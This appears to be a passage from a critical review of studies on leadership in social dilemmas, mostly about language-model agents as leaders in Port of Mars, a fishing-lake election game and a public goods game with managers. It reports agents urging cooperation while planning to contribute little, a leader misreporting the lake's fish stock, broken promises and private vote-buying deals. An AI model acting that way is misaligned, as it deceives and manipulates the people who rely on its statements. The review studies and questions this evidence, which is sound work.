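A rough calculation from leaders' actual contributions and followers' average responses avoids this problem. Under a pro-social leader, it gives totals of about 14.7 tokens in the Truth version, 14.3 in Hide and 14.2 in Lie. Truth ranks first, as in the published abstract, but by only about half a token out of 20. That gap could be due to chance or to differences between the samples. Chai ran the whole Truth version in August 2021, while about 60 per cent of players in the other two versions had taken part in March. The Truth version also had a smaller share of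 women.

Cartwright, Xue and Chai (2024), in *ECIN Replication Package for "Leadership in a social dilemma"*, include data from a second experiment that is not in the thesis, so the published paper may have stronger evidence. According to the abstract, a leader's claim to be pro-social "boosts efficiency, even if the signal is not fully credible".

A group can become more efficient without every member gaining. Suppose a pro-self leader falsely claims to be pro-social and gives 3 tokens, about the average for such leaders. The claim leads the three followers to give about one extra token in total, which adds 0.4 to each member's earnings. If the three followers split this contribution equally, each would gain slightly. But since only about three followers in ten respond to the message, the extra token will often come from one person. That follower loses 0.6, while the leader and the two followers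 who ignored the claim each gain 0.4.

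## Language-model leaders in the Port of Mars game

The selfish leader in the Mars simulation urged the group to put the port's health first, then planned to contribute little to it. Slumbers and colleagues raise the possibility that selfish leaders keep the settlement alive by persuading others to contribute, but several of the study's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation.

### The game

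Port of Mars began as a card game for people, which Janssen, Gharavi and Yichao (2020) introduced in *Keeping Up Shared Infrastructure on a Port of Mars*. Five players share infrastructure whose condition, called system health, starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round. If it reaches zero, everyone loses.

Each player receives ten time blocks per round. A block spent on system health raises it by one point. Players can instead use blocks to buy resources, which they trade and combine into "accomplishments" worth points. If the settlement survives, the player with the most points wins.

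The group has 50 blocks a round and needs 25 of them to offset wear. It also faces unpredictable events, many of them harmful. There is normally one event per round, but two if system health is below 65 and three if it is below 35, so a neglected settlement declines faster. A few accomplishments, which players nicknamed "dirty cards", require no resources from their owner and damage system health instead.

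Unlike the leader in the public goods game, a leader in Port of Mars receives no share of what others contribute. A selfish leader still benefits from persuading followers to spend blocks on health, because this helps the settlement survive. Since only one player can win, the leader also benefits when rivals have fewer blocks left to turn into points.

### How the agents play a round

Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five settlers. The researchers chose it because access was free, and it is much weaker than current models. The work dates back to 2024, when Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen presented a workshop version called *A Generative Port of Mars*.

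Each agent's prompt explained the SVO measure and its four bands, and assigned the agent an angle of −15, 0, 15, 30 or 60 degrees. The agents may have been acting out the name of their band more than weighing rewards by the angle. One agent assigned −15 degrees, for example, began its plan by noting that its angle "classifies me as Competitive".

Games lasted nine rounds, though the agents did not know this. In each round they dealt with any events, held a meeting, made private plans, spent their blocks, traded, and decided whether to claim or discard accomplishments.

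A single call to the model writes everyone's lines in the meeting, with all five angles in view, so the meeting is less of a conversation than it sounds. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues complain in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that cooperation among language-model agents is often "scripted or orchestrated", as it is in these meetings.

A second model call summarizes the meeting for each player. Each agent then decides separately how many blocks to spend and gives its reasons. The prompt for that decision contains the summary but not the transcript, so a leader's appeal can affect a follower's spending only if the summary conveys some of it. The sample summaries that the researchers gave the model are single sentences about a player's own position, such as wanting to spend coins on the port's health, and none of them mentions a leader.

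It is also unclear whether followers could see what the leader spent. The prompts printed in the paper show each agent the port's total health but not what other players spent. Slumbers and colleagues also mention a summary of health spending in the previous round, but don't say whether it lists each player separately. If agents learned only the total, a follower who spent 5 blocks out of a total of 23 could work out that the other four had spent 18 between them, but not that the leader had spent 3. If the summary listed individual amounts, followers could compare the leader's spending with its appeals, and might copy its low spending.

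### Spending and survival without a leader

Before adding leaders, Slumbers and colleagues ran games in which all five agents were equals. The least and most generous agents behaved very differently.

| Agent's angle | Blocks paid per round | Average final points | Dirty cards used when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° | about 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 60° | about 7 | 4 | 20% |

Each unit of an agent's speciality resource takes two blocks, so the agent with an angle of −15 could get three units with its 7 remaining blocks, while the agent with an angle of 60 could get only one. The low-angle agents also rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered.

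The selfish agents depended on the generous, high-angle agents, and settlements collapsed when those agents contributed less than usual. In another set of games, the researchers replaced the 30-degree agent with one at −30, and the groups did worse. Even their average points were often lower, probably because every collapse reduced all five scores to zero.

The blocks an agent contributed only partly measure what it did for the settlement. One dirty card in the printed examples takes 13 points off system health, which is more than the −15 agent contributed over four rounds. An agent could therefore contribute as much as it urged others to and still leave the settlement worse off. The agents rarely mentioned dirty cards in meetings, although contributions to system health were a major topic.

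Survival was the outcome in 81 per cent of games with meetings and 71 per cent of games without them. Agents at every angle contributed more with meetings, and the increase was statistically significant at every angle except 15 and 30 degrees. Even the agent at −15 degrees contributed significantly more, so talk did not simply shift contributions onto the others. Its use of dirty cards did not change significantly.

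Human groups have survived less consistently. In the card game, 18 of 19 groups of students survived. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* that only 15 of 41 groups survived an online version. Slumbers and colleagues suggest two reasons why their agents survived more often than the online players: the model may be cooperative whatever angle it is given, and its agents always hold a meeting, whereas people can stay silent.

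The assigned angles also seem to influence the agents more than measured angles influence people. In the online game, each extra degree was associated with 0.017 more blocks per round, after adjusting for other differences. Over the 75 degrees between the −15 and 60 agents, that is about 1.3 blocks per round, compared with about 4 in the simulation. This calculation is rough, but an earlier comparison in the simulation supports the same conclusion. Slumbers and colleagues prompted agents with four cultural outlooks that the card players' survey had measured. Depending on the outlook, the agents' average spending over a game ranged from 13 to 34 blocks, while people's ranged only from 47.5 to 52.5. However, the four outlooks ranked in the same order for agents and people on the use of dirty cards.

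A selfish language-model leader may so be an exaggerated version of a selfish human one. The −15 leader is also a rare type. Of the 165 people in the online groups that played without computer-controlled replacements, 27 were individualistic and only 2 were competitive.

### Three ways of naming a leader

Slumbers and colleagues then gave one agent the title of leader and varied who knew about it:

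- only the leader knew, and could choose to tell the others;
- everyone knew;
- everyone except the leader knew, and the followers were unaware that the leader had not been told.

They report how often each agent won under each leader. Since nobody wins if the settlement collapses, the five agents' winning percentages under one leader should add up to the survival rate under that leader. Adding these figures for all five leaders gives 414 when everyone knew, 336 when the leader did not know and 334 when only the leader knew. Dividing by five gives the average survival rate:

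414 / 5 = 82.8 per cent

336 / 5 = 67.2 per cent

334 / 5 = 66.8 per cent

This calculation assumes one winner in each surviving game. If the researchers counted a tie as two wins, survival was somewhat lower.

The leaderless games fill the remaining cell of a two-by-two comparison, because in those games there was no leader for anyone to know about.

| | Leader knows | Leader does not know |
|---|---|---|
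| Followers know | 83% | 67% |
| Followers do not know | 67% | 81% (no leader) |

Slumbers and colleagues compare the three leadership conditions with one another and credit the highest survival rate to the presence of a recognized leader. That explanation is hard to believe because, compared with the leaderless games, a leader whom everyone knew about raised survival by only about two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The drop of about 14 points when only one side knew stands out more. It left survival slightly below the 71 per cent for groups that held no meetings.

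Slumbers and colleagues say that they tested each variant over 50 games. If they had divided those games equally among five leaders, every winning percentage and all three totals would be multiples of ten. They probably ran 50 games for each leader, or 250 per condition. In that case, a gap of 16 points is much too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Followers know who leads both when only the leader is unaware of its role and when everyone is told, so the 16-point difference in survival rates between these conditions should come from telling the leader. A leader who knows its role might speak differently, contribute more, trade more fairly or use fewer dirty cards, but survival rates alone cannot show which of these changes mattered.

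Cheap talk is still possible when the agent doesn't know it is the leader, because it can speak in the meeting and urge others to contribute, as any member can. Followers might also address it as their leader, which would reveal its role.

Both conditions in which only some agents know who the leader is have a more basic problem, because a single call to the model writes all five agents' lines. The printed prompt has one field for naming leaders, and Slumbers and colleagues do not explain how they filled it for these meetings. If the field named the leader, the model wrote the "unaware" leader's lines from a prompt that gave away that agent's role. If the field was blank, followers who were supposed to know who led them spoke without that information.

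### The two examples

Slumbers and colleagues illustrate the cheap-talk reading with two rounds from games that the −15 agent led. In one, the leader told the meeting, "We can't focus solely on our individual goals." In its private plan, it then noted that the port's health would fall to 27, low enough to bring three events, and continued, "I prioritize my own goals this round." The leader recognized the danger it was warning about and still planned to contribute very little.

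In the other example, the leader said that the group had to put the port's survival first and could worry about personal goals later. It also told everyone to conserve their coins (the prompt's name for time blocks), although unspent coins disappear at the end of a round. In its private plan, the leader described the port's health as stable and saw an opportunity to pursue its own goals, contradicting itself about both the state of the port and what to do.

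Both plans borrow heavily from the researchers' planning prompt, which includes five sample plans to show the agents how to answer. In one sample, a player sees "an opportunity to focus on acquiring resources for my goals" while the port is stable, and contributes minimally to keep health above the critical threshold. The leader's second plan repeats this sample almost word for word. The first plan's phrase about allocating a minimal amount comes from another sample.

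Every agent saw the same samples, including one with a contribution of 8 blocks, so which one the −15 agent chose to imitate may still reflect its role. But the agent may have copied the claim that the port was stable along with the rest of the text, so the claim is weak evidence that the leader privately believed something different from what it had told the group.

The model writes its meeting messages before its plan, in separate calls. When the leader made its appeal, it had not yet written a plan for what to contribute that round, so these examples cannot show that it was concealing one. Even a plan written beforehand would be evidence of intent only to the extent that a model's written reasoning reveals why it acts.

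The prompt also discouraged frank talk by instructing the model to let the conversation reflect the players' personalities without mentioning them directly. It made an exception for a leader, but the wording is unclear about whether a leader could mention its personality or only its title. A model following these instructions would have had little reason to write "I am competitive and plan to keep my coins", whatever it expected the agent to do.

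The model may also tend to use cooperative language in any meeting. In the one meeting that Slumbers and colleagues print in full, four of the five speakers praise teamwork or sharing, and only the Entrepreneur suggests that players should compete for what they need. If this group had the usual five angles, three of its members were pro-self, including at least two of the four who praised cooperation.

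The −15 agent probably led about 150 games across the three conditions, each with up to nine meetings. Slumbers and colleagues chose two of these meetings as examples and do not report how often the leader's words and spending disagreed in the others. The two examples show the leader's plans to contribute little, but not the amounts it contributed. Elsewhere in their appendix, a −15 agent's plan ends with a contribution of 2 blocks when the port's health is 47, while a pro-social agent's plan at the same level ends with 5.

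They also do not compare the agent's spending as leader with its spending when nobody led. If the −15 agent spent 3 blocks a round in both cases, being leader changed at most what it said. If it spent 3 when nobody led but 5 as leader, it gave more while asking others to give more, and the two examples would misrepresent its usual behavior.

When only the leader knew its role, agents at four of the five angles won less often in games they led than in games that others led. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that these leaders used cheap talk to hide selfish play but didn't have the benefit of being recognized as leaders. Yet a leader who persuades rivals to spend on the port while saving its own blocks should win more often, so if these leaders were trying to do that, they failed.

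### Why groups did worse under generous leaders

In all three conditions, groups survived less often as the leader's angle rose, and least often when it was 30 or 60. This is the main result behind the cheap-talk interpretation. Slumbers and colleagues link it to van Dijk and de Cremer's finding that pro-self leaders act more in their own interest, and take the idea of cheap talk from Cartwright, Chai and Xue. On this account, a selfish leader wants the port to survive so that the leader can win, and uses its position to get others to contribute.

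The same pattern appeared when the leader did not know it was leading, so deliberate exploitation of the position cannot explain it in that condition. The leader's planning prompt there should also be much the same as in a game without a leader, apart from anything passed on in the meeting summary. At least part of the pattern must therefore come from how followers behave when they hear who leads them, or from how the model scripts their meetings.

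Slumbers and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that generous leaders already contribute nearly as much as they can. The 60 agent contributes about 7 of its 10 blocks and could add 3 more, while the −15 agent could add 7. If being named leader makes an agent plan to contribute more to the port, a selfish agent's contributions could rise much further than a generous one's. The group would then survive more often under a selfish leader because that leader contributed more, which is the opposite of the cheap-talk account.

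But lack of room to improve cannot explain why some groups did worse with a leader than without one, because a leader with nothing to add should do no harm. In two of the three conditions, average survival was 67 per cent, and the groups with the most generous leaders did worst. Those groups must therefore have survived less often than groups without a leader, 81 per cent of which survived.

The makeup of the groups may explain some of the pattern. All five angles were present in every game, so the choice of leader also determined the followers. The −15 leader's followers had angles of 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, an average of 26, while the 60 leader's followers had angles of −15, 0, 15 and 30, an average of 7.5. If generous agents respond more to being told that they have a leader, a selfish leader would appear more effective because the most generous agent was among its followers. Keeping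 the same four followers and changing only the leader's angle would remove this problem.

Followers might also contribute less when they expect a generous leader to cover any shortfall, a risk that Wang and colleagues point out in games where the group must meet a minimum. The published figures do not show how much followers contributed under each leader, so they are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

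Slumbers and colleagues also compared the best-performing groups. Among the games with the most spending on health, the most equal scores came from groups with an unaware leader, and the highest average points came from groups in which everyone knew. They suggest that an unaware leader provides the benefits of leadership without the cheap talk. However, this comparison covers only the best games from each condition. On average, groups with unaware leaders survived about 14 percentage points less often than groups with no leader.

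### Leaders among human players

The idea that leaders manipulate others in this game predates the simulation. After the card game, Janssen and colleagues asked players whom they saw as the group's leader. Winners were more likely than other players to be named. They also used more dirty cards and tended to contribute less to the infrastructure, though the difference in contributions fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Janssen and colleagues thought these leaders might have understood the game better, but also gave a "more cynical explanation", that the leaders had manipulated others into decisions that helped them win. Groups that agreed on who their leader was did not earn significantly more points than other groups.

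The online game gives this suspicion some support. Among the groups that survived, winners were more self-interested than the other players and wrote a larger share of the messages in the first three rounds. Players whom others saw as leaders also wrote more and earned more points than average. Of the 47 people in surviving groups who named a leader, 18 named the winner, about twice the number expected if each had picked one of the five players at random.

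Janssen and colleagues found that people who wrote a larger share of their group's messages contributed slightly more to system health. The estimate implies that someone who wrote 40 per cent of the messages contributed about 0.2 blocks more per round than someone who wrote 20 per cent. One player pointed out that 7 blocks each would make only 35 and asked, "let's all do 8?" If players who made such appeals had usually kept their own blocks, those who wrote more would probably have contributed less.

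These are correlations. Players named their leaders only after the game, so some may have called a player the leader because that player had just won.

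## Elected and managing agents: policies, promises and private deals

The leader in Port of Mars has no formal power, but two studies from 2026 gave language-model agents leadership roles with formal powers. In one, a leader sets the group's harvest policy and is the only member who sees the true catches. In the other, a manager can fine and reward workers, and candidates for the job can offer private deals in exchange for votes.

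### A lake with an elected leader

In Faulkner and colleagues' game, the agents are fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each game lasts at most six months. Each month, candidates publish policy agendas, voters elect one candidate, and everyone decides privately how much to catch. The leader then reports on the catches, and the group discusses them. When agents decide how much to catch, their instructions include the winning agenda.

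Four of the eight agents are candidates with assigned SVO angles, and the other four are voters with no assigned angle. In a "balanced" group, one candidate is altruistic, one pro-social, one individualistic and one competitive. For comparison, the researchers also ran groups with one permanent leader and groups with no leader.

If the lake is full and grows by the average factor of 2, the sustainable catch is 6.25 tons each, because eight fishermen then leave 50 tons, which double to 100. Even that catch is risky, because growth falls below 2 about half the time. If the remaining 50 tons grow by a factor of only 1.5, the lake starts the next month at 75 tons, and the sustainable catch drops to about 3.1 tons each.

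The next table shows the average monthly catch of permanent leaders and how long their groups lasted when the prompt told agents to be honest.

| Permanent leader | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0 tons, 5.2 months | 2.1 tons, 5.5 months | 4.3 tons, 6.0 months |
| Pro-social | 4.9 tons, 5.8 months | 3.9 tons, 6.0 months | 5.1 tons, 6.0 months |
| Individualistic | 9.1 tons, 3.2 months | 9.2 tons, 3.0 months | 5.4 tons, 5.5 months |
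| Competitive | 34.7 tons, 1.1 months | 49.0 tons, 1.0 month | 64.5 tons, 1.0 month |
| No leader | 1.9 months | 3.5 months | 5.9 months |

Competitive leaders took many times the sustainable catch, and their groups almost always emptied the lake of fish in the first month. Pro-social leaders stayed below 6.25 tons with all three models.

The followers overfished too. A game ends when fewer than about 5 tons remain, so a GPT-4o group whose game ended in the first month must have caught at least 95 tons. If the competitive leader took about 35, the seven followers took at least 60, or nearly 9 each. Under a permanent pro-social leader, the same model's groups caught about 38 tons a month in total, or 4.7 for each follower.

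In the first month, followers had seen the leader's agenda but nobody's catch, so the agenda probably explains much of the difference. But GPT-4o groups with no leader also collapsed quickly, which suggests that these followers overfish unless someone gives them a limit. Of the pro-social and competitive leaders, only the pro-social ones gave a limit in their agendas.

### What elections added

Faulkner and colleagues report that, across all three models, groups with elections survived 129 per cent longer and caught 55 per cent more fish than groups without a leader. The averages in their tables imply smaller gains, about 58 and 43 per cent. The following figures average those tables over every combination of model, group size and prompt, including some groups of 20 agents.

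| Leadership | Months survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Permanent pro-social leader | 5.5 |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 5.3 |
| Elected leader | 4.7 |
| No leader | 3.0 |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 2.6 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 |

Elections did better than a permanent leader of unknown type, but worse than a permanent leader who was reliably pro-social. They helped mainly because voters usually chose a pro-social or altruistic candidate, and competitive candidates often got no votes.

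The benefit also depended on the model. Gemini groups without a leader already survived for 5.9 months under the honest prompt, because each agent took only about 2.4 tons a month. Elections nearly doubled these groups' total catch, from 114 tons to 213, but didn't make them last longer.

Competitive agents took much less when they had to win an election. In balanced GPT-4o groups they averaged 11.5 tons a month, compared with 34.7 as permanent leaders. Part of this drop may be because groups that survive the first month often have fewer fish to take. The elected leader's policy may also have restrained them, though they still took more than twice as much as the pro-social candidates.

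This made elected groups less equal. In the paper's "Gini index", a higher value means more equal catches, the reverse of the usual Gini coefficient, and 1 means that everyone caught the same amount. With GPT-4o and the honest prompt, the index was 0.97 under a permanent pro-social leader and 0.79 with elections. For comparison, if one fisherman takes 34.7 tons and seven others take 9.3 each, the index is 0.78.

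### Selfish candidates who said so

The voters had an easy choice, because selfish candidates described their plans openly. The prompt instructed candidates to hide their SVO angle from voters. But in the printed examples, the individualistic candidate lists "Maximize Personal Gain" as its first principle and promises in its agenda to create divisions among the other fishermen. When allowed to deceive, the same type of candidate published a plan to bend the rules "without getting caught", and a voter cited this plan as a reason for voting against the candidate.

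These candidates therefore failed at the cheap talk that would have served them best. An individualist would have lost nothing by copying the pro-social agenda word for word, and voters in the first month could not have told the two apart. The elections show that these models vote against declared selfishness, but they give little evidence of whether voters can spot a selfish candidate who sounds generous.

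The competitive candidate proposed giving everyone a quota to keep up a "semblance of fairness", while arguing that it should get a larger share as leader. This resembles the sense of entitlement that De Cremer and van Dijk measured in students with a leader's title, but the candidate openly asked for the larger share.

These agents kept speaking up after losing an election. In balanced groups, other members referred to competitive and pro-social candidates at rates that did not differ significantly. In one printed GPT-4o discussion, an altruistic leader proposed a quota of 4.1 tons. Jack, an individualist who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6, citing livelihoods. Several voters repeated the request in nearly the same words, and the leader raised the quota to 5 tons and then to 5.5. Jack gave up nothing to make the appeal, which added about 11 tons to the group's planned catch.

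### Permission to deceive, and a false report

Half of the games used a prompt that let agents conceal their reasoning or "manipulate information presented publicly". In games with elected leaders and eight agents, this prompt reduced average survival from 5.4 months to 3.3 for GPT-4.1, but only from 4.5 to 4.1 for GPT-4o, and did not reduce it for Gemini.

Permanent individualistic leaders reacted most strongly. With Gemini, these leaders raised their catch from 5.4 tons a month to 15.3, and their groups' survival fell from 5.5 months to 2.3. With GPT-4o, their catch rose from 9.1 tons a month to 14.6. Pro-social leaders took about the same as before.

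Surprisingly, this permission changed catches, which are private choices and not public statements. The prompt may have made the models play more ruthlessly by implying that the game called for it. Voters received the same prompt, so the leaders did not necessarily cause the drop in survival. An experiment that gave permission only to the leader would separate the leader's effect from the voters'.

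Leaders could also lie about the past, since only they saw the true catches before writing the report. Faulkner and colleagues print three sample reports, all of which list every fisherman's catch correctly. But one, written by a competitive leader with permission to deceive, makes a false statement about the state of the lake. The fishermen had tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The leader doubled the 100 tons before subtracting the catch, and told the group that 56 tons remained.

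Faulkner and colleagues interpret this as an attempt at false reassurance, but it could also be a mistake. The leader showed its calculation, and any reader could have noticed that the fish multiplied in it before the fishermen caught them. In any case, the report came too late to influence anyone's catch, because the lake was already empty. The agents were also told in their general instructions that everyone's catch would become known at the end of the month, so they had little reason to falsify individual figures. Three examples are too few to show how often leaders misreported.

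### How the leaders argued

To compare the leaders' language, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify what permanent GPT-4o leaders said in discussions. It labelled each statement by whether it was mainly cooperative and whether it persuaded by logic, emotion or the speaker's credibility. The table gives the results under the honest prompt.

| Leader | Cooperative statements | Logic | Emotion | Credibility |
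|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 74% | 51% | 22% | 26% |
| Pro-social | 71% | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| Individualistic | 39% | 76% | 11% | 13% |
| Competitive | 36% | 70% | 10% | 20% |

Selfish leaders made about half as many cooperative statements as generous leaders. They also used logical arguments more, often to justify their own larger catch.

Permission to deceive did not make selfish leaders sound more cooperative. Cooperative statements stayed at 36 per cent of the competitive leaders' total. Generous leaders changed more. Altruistic leaders' cooperative statements fell to 64 per cent, and both generous types shifted towards logic. Faulkner and colleagues describe the stable scores as a "cooperative mask", but the term does not fit competitive leaders, whose statements were mostly uncooperative. The competitive leaders' scores also come from very few meetings, because their groups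 rarely lasted beyond the first month.

### Why selfish leaders ruined the lake but not the port

In Port of Mars, groups survived most often under the most selfish leader, but in the lake game such leaders caused immediate collapse. The two games differ in at least three ways that could explain this.

The first is how much damage one member can do. A Port of Mars leader who contributes nothing withholds 10 time blocks. The other four players can still cover the 25 blocks of wear by contributing 6.25 each, although harmful events and the leader's dirty cards would increase the amount needed. On the lake, only the stock limits a single catch, so a leader can take more than the followers can offset by fishing less. After a GPT-4.1 leader has taken 49 tons, the other seven can share only 1 ton if the lake is to refill. After a Gemini leader has taken 64.5 tons, the lake cannot refill at the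 average growth rate even if nobody else fishes.

The leaders also have different powers. On the lake, the leader's agenda is the group's official policy, and followers see it when they decide. In the simulation by Slumbers and colleagues, followers deciding what to spend saw a leader's appeal only through a short summary of the meeting. A selfish leader on the lake therefore had more influence, and used it to announce that it would put itself first. In the two printed examples from Port of Mars, the selfish leader talked about the common good instead.

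The followers also differed. In Port of Mars, every group contained all five angles, so a selfish leader had more generous followers. The lake's voters had no assigned angle, and GPT-4o voters overfished when left alone. The lake is the cleaner test in this respect because a permanent leader's followers have the same instructions whatever the leader's type.

The first difference is probably the most important, because a catch of 50 tons or more makes the lake collapse whatever anyone says. Yet GPT-4o's competitive leaders took less than that, and their groups collapsed because followers overfished as well. In those groups, the leader's policy and the followers' habits must also matter. The leaders' angles do not match exactly either, since those of the competitive leaders on the lake ranged from −12 to −45 degrees. Capping every catch at 12.5 tons, an eighth of the full lake, would show how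 much of the collapse comes from the leader's own fishing.

### Speech without a manager

Seyedin and colleagues designed a public goods game in which five players have 20 tokens each. They gave the agents no personality but prompted each one to maximize its own earnings. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

In one experiment, five copies of the same model played without a manager, and the researchers varied whether the copies could talk. Every copy could send messages, so this tests speech within the group, not a leader's speech. The table shows average contributions.

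| Model | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| Grok | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

Public messages more than doubled average contributions. Private messages helped less, probably because a member who receives one doesn't know whether the others have heard the same thing. For human followers, Chai and Cartwright proposed an explanation based on mutual expectations, which would predict the same pattern.

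Seyedin and colleagues mostly report "cooperation rates", which count any contribution above zero as cooperation. These rates are less informative than average contributions, because GPT-4o scores almost 100 per cent while usually giving only half its tokens, and Claude scores 100 per cent whether it gives 10 or 20.

The results are also unstable. The study ran the condition without messages or a manager twice, in separate experiments. Gemini contributed 12.0 tokens in one and 5.6 in the other, while DeepSeek's cooperation rate was 64 per cent in one and 97 per cent in the other. The paper gives no estimates of variance. Its main text describes five games per condition, but an appendix gives a range of two to five. Only large differences, or patterns that several models share, deserve much confidence.

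We also should not expect people to keep up such high contributions, because their giving usually declines. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, by contrast, seven of eleven models gave more at the end of the game than at the start.

### What the manager changed

According to Seyedin and colleagues, a manager with the power to punish restores cooperation among selfish models. Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16 per cent without a manager to 100 per cent with one, and Qwen's rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent. But the groups with managers could also talk, unlike the groups they were compared with. Speech alone brought Grok's rate to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent. The manager's effect beyond that of speech was therefore small for Grok and uncertain for Qwen.

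Mixed groups provide better evidence that a manager helps. When five different models played together with messages and an elected manager, at least 99 per cent of decisions were cooperative. Without the manager, the rate fell by 9 to 20 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen. In mixtures with both Qwen and Grok, those two moved towards giving nothing by the last round. One Qwen agent among four Claude agents kept contributing, so a large enough majority of generous members could keep others contributing without a manager.

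Another experiment put a permanent manager running on one model in charge of four workers running on another, which comes close to changing the leader while holding the followers fixed. Groups with Claude workers contributed 19.9 tokens on average under a Grok manager but only 10.0 under a Qwen manager. Groups with Qwen workers contributed 18.4 under a Claude manager and 13.4 under a GPT-4o manager. All of these groups had cooperation rates above 90 per cent, so the cooperation rate obscures these differences.

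A manager could lower contributions by suggesting a modest amount. Levy and colleagues found that a human leader's suggestion acted as an upper limit on what members gave, and 10 tokens looks like a suggested figure. The managers' messages would show whether this explains the lower contributions. With only two games per pairing, the result could also be partly due to chance.

### Broken promises and visible punishment

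The study counts a promise as broken when an agent's contribution differs from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or a quarter of that amount. Across all experiments, Qwen made 143 promises that named an amount and broke 13.3 per cent of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Its rate was higher in some conditions and reached 33.5 per cent when agents could send only public messages and had no manager.

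Grok had the same goal as Qwen and also gave almost nothing when it could not talk, but its rate was only 0.9 per cent. Once the models could talk, Grok mostly did what it said and Qwen often did not, so selfish play is a poor guide to whether a model will keep its word.

The researchers also varied who could see the manager's punishments. With open punishment, everyone learned who had lost tokens, how many, and why. With hidden punishment, only the target learned about it. With anonymous punishment, the target saw the loss but wasn't told why it happened or who imposed it, although only the manager could punish.

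| Model | Promises broken, open punishment | Promises broken, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that accountability keeps most models honest. The direction is fairly consistent, but the changes are tiny. Five agents produce at most 500 public messages in five games of 20 rounds, so 2 per cent is no more than ten messages. Gemini's rate was higher with hidden punishment (11.3 per cent) than with anonymous punishment, which does not fit a simple rule that less visibility means less honesty. The appendix lists only Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen for this experiment, so the source of the Gemini and DeepSeek figures is unclear.

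Only the manager's use of punishment became less visible to the group. In all three versions, the manager could see every contribution and workers could see only the total. If managers broke more promises when the group could not see them punish, that would be important evidence about leaders. But the study reports promise-breaking by model and does not separate managers from workers, so the extra broken promises may have come from either.

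### Paying the manager

The agents voted for a manager every five rounds. The incumbent defended its record, candidates gave speeches, and each could write privately to individual voters. In one version of the game, the manager received a salary of 5 extra tokens a round.

| Model | Private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
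| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

A salary could encourage vote-buying because it can cover the cost of rewarding supporters. A candidate with its own vote needs two more for a majority of five. Each token that a manager spends on a reward gives the recipient three, so the manager can give two supporters 6 tokens each per round at a total cost of 4. A salary of 5 leaves the manager with a gain of 1 token a round, whereas an unpaid manager loses 4 unless the office benefits it in some other way. When the job cost the manager 3 tokens a round, offers became less frequent.

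The "deal offer" category included more than attempts to buy votes. In one of the paper's examples, Claude says it will reward those who cooperate and asks for the recipient's vote, which could be an ordinary campaign promise. In another, Qwen offers to give 10 tokens if the recipient does the same, without mentioning an election. Seyedin and colleagues had not checked these categories against human judgment. They acknowledge that outsiders may find it hard to tell a corrupt deal from good management, and groups managed by Claude, which was among the models most inclined to offer deals, earned the most.

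The researchers could trace some deals from the offer through the vote to the reward. Both sides kept their word in only 18 per cent of these deals. The voter broke 39 per cent and the manager 33 per cent, which leaves about a tenth unexplained. If managers owed the reward only after receiving the vote, voters kept their side in roughly 51 per cent of the traced deals, and managers gave the reward in only about a third of those.

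This is the study's only figure for broken promises by managers alone, and it is considerably worse than any model's overall rate. Private deals may be especially easy to break because nobody else hears them. The paper does not give the number of traced deals or compare paid managers with unpaid ones, so the figure is not evidence that a salary made managers less honest.

Managers can rarely have lost the job for breaking a deal. Voters replaced the incumbent in none of the 27 elections in single-model groups and in 4 of the 48 in mixed groups. In those four, Claude and Grok agents took the job from each other. The opposition usually split its votes among several challengers. The lake's voters rejected selfish candidates because they could read their plans, but these voters could not see how the manager had treated others in private.

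### Other agents in power

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents government offices such as a treasury or a parliament under three stylized constitutions. Another language model then searched the transcripts for abuses of power. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found a governance failure in 10 per cent of games under the constitution with the most collective oversight, and in 40 and 80 per cent under the other two. For GPT-5 mini, the rates were 30, 88 and 75 per cent. Judging by the percentages, there were only about ten games for each pairing of model and constitution. Both models failed least often under the most collective oversight, but the constitution with the most failures was different for each. A small Qwen model failed in every game under all three.

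That study measured rule-breaking and did not compare leaders' words with their actions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer because its ruler can misreport the size of a shared pool. Four agents draw on $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to the original amount. Three of them, the peasants, can take up to $30 each. The king then sees what they took and can take everything that remains. In one version, the king first announces how large the pool is, and the peasants see only that announcement.

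Each $3 that an agent takes earns it 1 point but lowers everyone's share of the remaining pool by 0.75 points. The taker therefore gains a net 0.25 points, and the other three agents lose a total of 2.25. The table shows the percentage of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five games per cell.

| Model | Four equals | With a king | With a king who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
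| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
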